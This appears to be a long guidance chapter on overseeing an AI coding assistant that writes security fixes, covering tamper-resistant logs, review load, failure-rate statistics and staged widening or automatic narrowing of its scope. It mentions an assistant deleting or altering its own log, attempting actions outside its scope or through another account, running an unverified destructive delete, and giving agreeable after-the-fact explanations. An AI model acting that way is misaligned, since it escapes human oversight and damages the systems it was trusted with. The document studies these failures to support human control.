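**The assistant can alter its own log.** An assistant that writes its log to a folder on its own machine might delete it while clearing temporary files. The PCI Security Standards Council requires organisations to copy logs promptly to a central server or other medium that is hard to modify, and to set up an alert for any change to existing entries. New entries should not trigger the alert. An engineer can test these protections by writing a dummy entry, then trying to edit and delete it from the assistant's account.

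She should also stop the logging service in a test copy and see whether anyone receives a warning. NIST's catalogue of controls lists shutting a system down as an option when its logging fails. That would be drastic for an online shop, but shutting down an AI assistant would do little harm because most fixes can wait an hour.

**The log omits failed attempts.** A refused request to open the payroll repository does no damage, but it is an early sign that the assistant is straying from its task. PCI DSS requires logs to include invalid access attempts and to show whether each event succeeded. The nightly refusal script makes this easy to check. If the script makes 30 forbidden requests and only 18 refusals appear in the log, 12 are missing.

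**Secrets end up in the log.** A log that stores all program output will include any password a program prints. Storing more output helps investigators, but it also makes the log more valuable to a thief. The PCI Security Standards Council advises organisations to store only essential information in logs, and requires them to limit log access to people who need it for their jobs. To identify a credential, the log needs only the issuer's reference number, not the credential itself. The team can reuse the test with a made-up secret by having a program print it, then searching every log for it, including backups and the systems that receive copies. Any transcripts the team needs to keep in full should go to a separate store that fewer people can open.

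### Why the assistant's explanation is not evidence of the cause

An explanation that the assistant gives after an accident, as in the PocketOS case, is weak evidence of why it acted. The model writes the explanation from the conversation, which includes the commands, their results and the question. Another model that had no part in the event could write an equally convincing explanation from the same transcript.

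The question can also influence the assistant's answer. If an engineer asks whether it misread the ticket, it may agree, and it may also agree if she asks whether the documentation was unclear.

Reviewers can still check some statements in an assistant's explanation against the log. TechRadar reports that the PocketOS assistant wrote that it had guessed and had failed to verify its assumptions, but this didn't explain why it acted. A complete action log could confirm the failure to verify, because it would show no volume lookup before the delete command, but it couldn't confirm that the assistant had guessed.

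Many assistants also write out some reasoning before they act. Czarniak recommends logging this text, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommends logging it "where possible". Reasoning written before the command is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it was part of the model's input when the model produced the command. But it may omit other influences on the model, so an investigator should treat it as a lead rather than a finding.

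The action log can show which command ran, when, with which credential, on which resource and with what result. It can also show what the assistant had read by then. That is enough to revoke a token, restore a file or remove a permission without knowing why the assistant acted.

Suppose the assistant edits a deployment script while updating SheetReader, and later says it misread the ticket. According to the log, it opened the ticket at 10:02, opened a contributor guide at 10:03 and edited the script at 10:04. The guide contains the line "update the deployment script with every new version". The order of events suggests that this line prompted the edit, but doesn't prove it. If the team needs to know the cause, it can run an experiment.

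In an isolated copy, the team runs the same model version on the same material 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. If the assistant edits the script in 14 of the runs with the line and in none of the runs without it, the line very probably contributed. One run of each kind would show little, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. The team can do this experiment only if the record includes the exact model version and everything the assistant read, and if the vendor still offers that version.

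### What the standards require and what they leave open

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies and many companies choose from. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, reproduces the relevant chapters in *Audit and Accountability (AU)* and *Configuration Management (CM)*, and shows which controls belong to each of its three baselines, Classes B, C and D. The table compares the catalogue with PCI DSS.

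| Subject | NIST SP 800-53 | PCI DSS | Open question for AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entries | Type, time, place, source, outcome and the identities involved | User, type, time, success or failure, origin and affected resource | Whether to record the model version, the material read and the eligibility rule |
| Changes | Review, approval, testing and a record of each decision | Reason, security impact, approval, testing and a way to return to a secure state | Whether one approval can cover many fixes |
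| A second person | An optional control that requires two people to authorise a change | For manual code reviews, a reviewer other than the author, plus management approval | Who counts as the author |
| Unauthorised changes | An optional regular review of changes | Assessors trace recent changes to their documents | Whether to match the assistant's records as well |
| Retention | A period the organisation chooses | At least 12 months | Whether this includes prompts and transcripts |

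Either standard would support most of the record for one fix, but a company could fill in every required field and still be unable to tell which model wrote the fix or what the model had read. The company could also fill in the identity field with the name of the assistant's account, which doesn't show who started the task. One NIST control comes closer to showing this, because it requires evidence that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. FedRAMP includes this control only in Class D, the strictest baseline.

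Reconciliation has a similar status. The closest NIST control is a review of system changes to find unauthorised ones, and no FedRAMP baseline includes it. Classes C and D require organisations to correlate audit records from different systems, but a cloud provider could probably satisfy an assessor on that point without matching the assistant's records to the platform's log one by one.

In AI guidance that is not binding on its own, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends that one named person be responsible for an AI system's actions, and that AI systems not give management-level approvals. PCI DSS itself allows automated code reviews, so a company might use a second AI model as the reviewer, but under this guidance a person would still have to authorise the release.

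The guidance is more flexible about patches for networked systems, where a person may approve each system separately or give one blanket approval, depending on the risk. With a blanket approval, 200 records may list an approver who saw none of the changes. Each record should therefore state what the approval covers and when it expires.

NIST plans more specific guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, with proposed topics that include single AI agents and groups of agents. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The only outline NIST had posted by then concerned predictive AI, a different kind of system from an assistant that writes fixes.

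Until NIST covers agents, an organisation can use an existing control in the catalogue that lets it define additional information for its audit records. If it uses that control to list the model version, the rule version, the material the agent read and the person who started the task, an assessor can check for them along with the standard fields.

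## When to widen the scope and when to narrow it

An organisation shouldn't widen an assistant's scope until the assistant's account has passed the permission checks and its audit trail is complete. Otherwise the performance figures are unreliable. If the assistant can merge its own pull requests, a merged fix no longer shows that a person accepted it. If some of its changes went through a developer's account, any faults in those changes will count against the developer.

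Suppose the company with the invented backlog meets both conditions. Over three months, its assistant opens a pull request for each of the 380 eligible tickets. Reviewers merge 300 unchanged and reject 30, and developers rewrite the other 50. The security manager now has to decide whether the assistant may do more.

### Five measures and their baselines

| Measure | What to count | Human baseline | How the figure can mislead |
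|---|---|---|---|
| Merged without rewriting | Pull requests merged as first written, out of all that the assistant opened | Developers' security fixes in the same repositories | Reviewers may approve fixes they haven't read |
| Reverted | Merged fixes that someone later rolls back | Rollbacks of similar human fixes | Nobody rolls back a fix that breaks nothing but leaves the flaw open |
| Flaws that reappear | Findings that return in a later scan or attack test | Reopened tickets that people had fixed | The count stays low if nobody repeats the attack |
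| Attempts outside the scope | Actions the ticket didn't call for, including refused ones | Refused requests from engineers working on similar tickets | Actions through another account may be missing |
| Review time | Minutes of a reviewer's attention, and days of waiting | Human fixes of the same type and size | It also falls when reviewers skim |

The company's assistant scores 79% on the first measure (300 ÷ 380). If reviewers merge 95% of developers' fixes as written, the assistant is creating extra work, but if they merge 75%, it is doing about as well as the developers.

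The baseline has to come from comparable fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from every agent it examined merged faster, on average, than human ones, possibly because they were narrower. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month at a software company with 802 developers. After allowing for size, they found that the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The two studies cover different code, but a security team could get either result from its own records, depending on which fixes it compares. For example, the assistant will look fast if the team compares the assistant's one-line fixes with its engineers' redesigns.

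A merge is also weak evidence in projects where people seldom review changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that a person wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

The company should start counting when a fix reaches production. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the Defense Factory's work on OpenAI's own systems, where follow-up checks found a gap between the patches people had merged and the fixes that were actually running. The faulty date handling in SheetReader is a reason to wait longer, since the finance team might notice it only at the end of the month. A fix should count as clean only after it has been live through at least one full monthly cycle.

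### What 300 merged fixes can show

If none of the 300 merged fixes fails, the true failure rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean fixes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate, it would be smaller. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound in this case. The general rule for n fixes without a failure, where p is the bound, is:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n
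```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If some fixes have failed, the calculation is longer, but any statistics program can do it.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures in 30 fixes | About 10% |
| No failures in 300 fixes | About 1% |
| No failures in 3,000 fixes | About 0.1% |
| 2 failures in 300 fixes | About 2.1% |

Suppose someone has to revert two of the 300 fixes. The observed rate is 0.7%, but the company can claim only that the true rate is probably below 2.1%. If developers reverted 6 of their last 400 similar fixes, or 1.5%, the assistant could be no better than they are, or somewhat worse, even though its observed rate is lower.

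The number of fixes behind a percentage therefore matters. OpenAI reports a rollback rate of 0.53% for the Defense Factory but does not give the number of fixes. The rate could come from one rollback in 189 fixes, which would put the upper bound at about 2.5%, or from ten in 1,887, which would put it at about 0.9%.

#### When the rule gives too low a bound

The fixes may not be independent. Suppose 250 of the 300 fixes are library updates, and 100 of those install the same new version in different repositories. If that version is sound, all 100 will probably succeed, so they provide little more evidence than one fix. The 250 updates then count as roughly 151 separate trials, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2% instead of 1.2%.

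**An average can obscure a higher failure rate in one class of fixes.** If both failures are among the 50 code repairs, the assistant has had no failures on library updates, while the upper bound on its failure rate for code repairs is about 12%. The company could extend library updates to more projects but should keep code repairs at their current scope.

**The company may have missed failures.** In a 2017 study cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% of security fixes were incomplete. At that rate, about 21 of the 300 fixes would leave part of the flaw open. If the company has found none, the assistant may be unusually good, or nobody may have looked carefully. Repeating the original attack, with a few variations, on 50 randomly chosen fixes would help show which is true.

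**Reviewers removed the worst fixes.** The 300 all passed human review, so the 2.1% describes the assistant and its reviewers together. Without reviewers, the 80 pull requests that people rewrote or rejected (21% of 380) would also have gone live, though some may have been harmless. The record supports continuing at the propose level but provides very little support for the apply level.

Most companies cannot support a claim of "below 0.1%". It would require 3,000 merged fixes, which would take two and a half years at 300 every three months, and the vendor will almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

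### Why easy tickets say little about hard ones

The same model can do well on one set of vulnerabilities and badly on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that fixed at least 80% of the vulnerabilities on PatchEval-Verified. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested it and one other model on six recent flaws whose complete fixes required changes in several files, functions or code paths. Of the 6,080 patches analysed, 26% removed the flaw without adding a new one or changing how the program behaved. Another 20% removed the flaw but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 54% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

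The two results are based on different standards of success, so the gap between them exaggerates the difference in difficulty. 1Password also gave the models wrong information about the cause or the fix in some runs, but even with carefully checked guidance, the success rate was only 31%. Critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back, and results varied widely among the six flaws. A company's success rate on its own difficult tickets may therefore differ from 26%, but a clean record on version updates will probably be a poor guide to it.

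Automated tests miss some faulty patches. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech tried ten combinations of model and agent software on 63 crashes from a US government competition and checked all 630 results by hand. They found that about 20% of the best combination's patches passed every automated check but were still wrong. The most common fault was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Many other patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. The researchers ran each combination only once on each crash, and newer models may do better, but ordinary code fixes clearly still need human review.

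The excluded classes of fixes can fail for different reasons. For example, a firewall change can fail because of a database replica that isn't mentioned in any file, and 300 successful library updates don't show whether the assistant would find that replica.

#### Limits on damage

A low failure rate can still be too high if one failure does enough harm. Suppose 1% of the assistant's library updates fail and each failure costs €1,000 to repair. The average cost is €10 per update. If only 0.1% of its changes to the identity provider fail, but each failure locks out the whole company and costs €5 million, the average cost is €5,000 per change, which is 500 times as high even though the assistant fails a tenth as often.

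The company couldn't confirm a 0.1% failure rate anyway. Its backlog contains 70 tickets for privileged systems, and a perfect record on all of them would support only the claim that the rate is below about 4%. But the company can limit the cost of each failure. For example, it could apply a change to one server first, have the old setting return automatically after ten minutes, and keep backups where the assistant's account can't reach them. If these measures reliably hold the loss from a failure to €10,000, even a 4% failure rate costs an average of €400 per change. The company can test a limit on damage in an afternoon by deliberately causing a failure on a copy of the system, whereas confirming a very low failure rate would take years.

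For every new class of fixes, the manager should ask for both a record of results and a tested limit on how much damage one bad change can do. People should keep handling any class without a credible limit, however good the record.

### Change one dimension at a time

A company can widen the scope by admitting a new type of fix, letting the assistant work on more systems, or raising its level of involvement. If the company does all three at once and failures rise, it won't know which change to reverse. Suppose the assistant has proposed library updates for the expenses application, and the company now lets it apply code repairs to the payment service. If two of those repairs go wrong, the cause could be the type of repair, the unfamiliar code or the missing review.

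*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations set an agent's "allowed autonomy" separately from its ability, based on how much accountability they are willing to accept. One criterion is reversibility, and the paper contrasts an agent that commits code with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. It predicts that at the higher levels, where an agent works across whole systems, faulty specifications will cause more failures than mistakes in execution. If so, the written eligibility rule needs more testing as the scope grows.

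OpenAI describes a similar separation in its own programme. It began with small batches and human review. As it gave its agents more work, it decided separately what they were allowed to change. When duplicate findings became a problem, it stopped routing findings to teams until the agents were better at recognising duplicates. It also kept agents from automatically reopening tickets, because a fix that had been merged but hadn't yet reached every server could look like a failure. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds it used for these decisions.

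An increase in volume is also worth treating as a separate step. Going from 5 open pull requests to 30 may affect how carefully people review them, even if the assistant's permissions stay the same.

### A defensible order of expansion

The assistant starts with small library updates and local code repairs, at the propose level. The company then adds the more dangerous classes of fixes in the order below, after work that teaches it something about them.

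| Step | What the assistant may newly do | Entry conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test-environment configuration | Propose changes to settings in a test environment, and later apply them | About 300 clean fixes in the starting scope, or a failure rate no worse than the human baseline; the environment shares no credentials, data or services with production; the team can rebuild it from scratch |
| 2. Reviewed changes to production configuration | Propose a change to one service, which an engineer checks and carries out | About 100 test changes with no unexplained effect; the proposal includes the tool's own plan and a list of live connections; an automatic rollback has worked in a rehearsal |
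| 3. Secrets with one known user | Prepare the replacement of a key, which a person issues and revokes | A good record in step 2 on the same service; the issuer's log shows a single user over at least 35 days; the issuer allows two working keys at once; the assistant never receives the key |
| 4. Privileged infrastructure | Choose a pre-tested script for one system, which an engineer runs | A record in steps 2 and 3; a tested limit on damage; a way in that doesn't depend on the system; written acceptance of the risk by a director |

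No standard sets these numbers. A company that could lose more from one mistake should ask for more evidence, and a small company may never have enough tickets for step 2.

**Test-environment configuration** comes first because mistakes there do little harm. It is also the most reasonable place to try the apply level, once the assistant has proposed changes there for a while. TechRadar's opinion piece draws a similar distinction between routine updates to a test system, which go ahead automatically, and changes to a production database, which a person must authorise. The team should compare the state of the environment before and after each change, since an effect that nobody predicted would be the most useful discovery. If the assistant narrows a firewall rule and an overnight job fails, the company learns about a missing record with little harm done.

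**Production configuration** should begin with one service whose owner wants the help. The type of change and the level of involvement stay the same as in the test environment, so a new kind of failure probably comes from the live system. The backlog's 110 such tickets are too few to show that the failure rate is much below 3%, so the company should judge this step mainly by whether the engineers found missing connections before each change, and by how quickly they recovered when they didn't.

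**Secrets with one known user** come next because replacing a key also means changing a live service, which the engineers will have practised in step 2. If even one request using the old key comes from an unexpected address, the key has more than one user and the ticket goes back to people. Signing and encryption keys stay excluded.

**Privileged infrastructure** may stay excluded permanently. There are few tickets to learn from, each system is different, and a mistake can lock out the people who would repair it. The assistant's diagnosis and draft plans may provide most of the benefit. A director can reasonably refuse step 4 if the engineers can patch the identity provider in an hour with a script they already have.

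Each step applies only to the service whose record justified it. If the assistant has a good record on the firewall in front of the product search, the company might admit a similar service after 20 clean changes instead of 100. It shouldn't admit the payment service on the basis of that record.

#### What the apply level would need

Before allowing fixes at the apply level, the company needs to know how often the assistant's changes would be unsafe to merge without review. It can measure this while people still review every pull request, by having reviewers record whether the first version was safe to merge before they ask for changes. If the next 300 small updates to one group of libraries are all judged safe as first written, the company can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate for that group is below about 1%. It could then let the assistant merge those updates in well-tested projects,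 with automatic rollback, while a person still checks one in ten.

### When to narrow the scope

A person should decide when to widen the assistant's scope, but narrowing should happen automatically. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes this arrangement for AI agents in general. An agent moves up a level on one skill only if its record is good enough and a person authorises the move, but it moves down automatically. Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company that builds such a system, and their small pilot tested the quality of written answers, not the promotion rule. The argument for the rule is that narrowing the scope by mistake delays some tickets by a few days, whereas failing to narrow it when necessary may let the next change take down a service.

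| Trigger | What happens at once | What has to happen before the scope returns |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant succeeds in an action outside its scope | The platform disables its account | The team removes the permission, adds the action to the refusal tests and checks for earlier uses |
| The platform refuses an action outside its scope | The assistant stops work on that ticket, and on that type of ticket if it happens again | An engineer finds what led to the attempt |
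| Log entries remain unexplained after the deadline | The assistant may only explain and draft | The team explains every entry |
| The vendor changes the model version | The assistant returns to the starting scope, at the propose level | The new version passes a replay of old tickets and builds its own record |
| Someone changes the assistant's permissions | The affected ticket types are suspended | The team repeats the permission check |
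| Reviewers are overloaded | The limit on open pull requests falls, and no new class enters | Waiting times and the results of planted faults return to normal for a month |

An out-of-scope action should trigger a response the first time, because it shows that a limit has failed. A few reverts, however, are normal. At the developers' baseline of 1.5%, the company would expect one or two in the next 100 fixes and would see five or more by chance only about 2% of the time, so five is a reasonable trigger. If the trigger were a single revert, the assistant would lose and regain its scope every few weeks, and people would soon start to ignore the rule. A single severe failure should still lead to a pause, whatever the revert rate.

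#### A new model version

A new model version is often better on average. Team Atlanta saw a clear improvement between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and found that the choice of model affected results more than the software around it did. Because the model matters this much, a new version is a reason to start a new count, as the old record describes a different model. A version that fixes more flaws overall may still be worse at one type, or more likely to edit files beyond the ticket.

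A company can prepare for a new version of the assistant by keeping a set of closed tickets with known correct fixes, including those where the previous version failed. When the new version arrives, the team runs it on copies of the old code, and an engineer compares its fixes with the known ones. A clean result on 60 tickets supports a failure rate below 5%, which is enough to restart the assistant at the propose level but not to let it apply changes again. The team should schedule this work before the vendor's deadline, because Czarniak warns that even a pinned version is eventually retired, which forces a migration.

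### How many fixes the reviewers can handle

Each expansion of scope relies on human review, which can weaken without any visible failure. In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached that goal. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

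| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The share of changes that people reverted stayed flat, so a manager who watched only merges and reverts would have seen a success.

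Some changes need no comment, and the automated reviews may have caught faults that people used to find. But He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and security incidents, and that developers may have used AI more for safer changes. They also studied all kinds of code at one company with an unusually generous AI budget, so their figures show what can happen to review under pressure but don't predict the effect of an assistant for security fixes.

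*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider sample, 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects, and its results are more mixed. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. In the group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools could have been the cause.

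#### Setting a limit

A company can calculate its weekly limit on new pull requests from the hours its reviewers have available. If four reviewers can each spare five hours a week for security fixes and a proper review takes one hour, they can handle 20 pull requests a week. If the assistant opens 30, the queue grows by 10 a week and reaches 120 after 12 weeks, unless the reviewers start to skim. A limit of 15 a week leaves time for second reviews and holidays.

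The average can be too high for a particular service. If only one of the four understands the payment service, its limit is five a week, even when the other three have time to spare. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

#### Planted faults

When reviewers request fewer corrections, the assistant may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting faults to find out which. The SQL repair that is correct except for the quotation marks left around the placeholder would be a good fault to plant. The platform must automatically block planted faults from being merged, and reviewers should know that the company plants them, but not when.

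The results also help estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted faults and find 30 real ones in the same period, there were probably about 50 real faults (30 ÷ 0.6), and about 20 are now in the code. This assumes the planted faults are about as hard to notice as the real ones. With only 10 planted faults, the estimate is rough, but it is a strong reason to look again at recent fixes.

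### Fast or staged rollout

Companies that favour a fast rollout can point out that attackers won't hold off until the assistant has completed 300 clean fixes. GitLab notes that the US vulnerability database has already published twice as many entries in 2026 as in all of 2025. It also describes two serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, that experts dismissed as unexploitable in 2012. In October 2026, AI models showed that they could be exploited. A ticket that looks safe to postpone can therefore become urgent even if the company's own code hasn't changed.

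Fast rollouts are also possible. GitLab's customer applied its profiles to 136 projects within a week of the profiles becoming available. According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, agents at Ramp, a financial technology company, found and fixed about 100 issues in six days. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. TechRadar points out that enough layers of manual review can cancel the benefit of automation.

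These vendor accounts describe speed and contain almost nothing about failures. GitLab doesn't report how many fixes the assistants wrote in the 136 projects, or how many were merged or later reverted. The customer may have switched on only false-alarm detection. The playbook advises companies to measure whether deployed fixes close exposures faster "without breaking services", but it gives no such figure for Ramp. People reviewed the pull requests at Ramp, and OpenAI began with small batches, so neither is an example of doing well after skipping the stages.

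The evidence for stages is more careful but indirect. Team Atlanta and 1Password show that wrong patches can look right, and He and colleagues show that review can become less thorough as volume grows. None of them compared a staged rollout with a fast one. A company with good tests and easy rollbacks might lose little by going faster, and the stages might mostly delay useful fixes.

Public records don't yet show that either defenders or attackers are getting faster. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to fix flaws reported through one large disclosure programme has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. They found no noticeable change so far in that time or in the time from disclosure to attack, despite many warnings about faster attackers. The records mostly cover software that vendors sell, so they may miss improvements inside individual companies.

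Some kinds of expansion can go faster than others. The company can reasonably turn on small library updates in 50 more repositories with good tests in a week, provided the reviewers have time and the same permission checks pass in each. It can undo a bad update in minutes, and a wider rollout produces evidence sooner, though it still has to wait through a monthly cycle before counting those updates as clean. A new type of fix, or a move from proposing fixes to applying them, should be introduced more slowly because it can fail in ways the existing record doesn't cover.

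A company under attack can add reviewers and postpone other work, as OpenAI suggests in a six-week plan for a security push. This speeds up fixes without removing any checks. If the four reviewers in the example reviewed for ten hours a week instead of five, they could handle 40 pull requests, and the assistant could clear the eligible tickets in about half the time.
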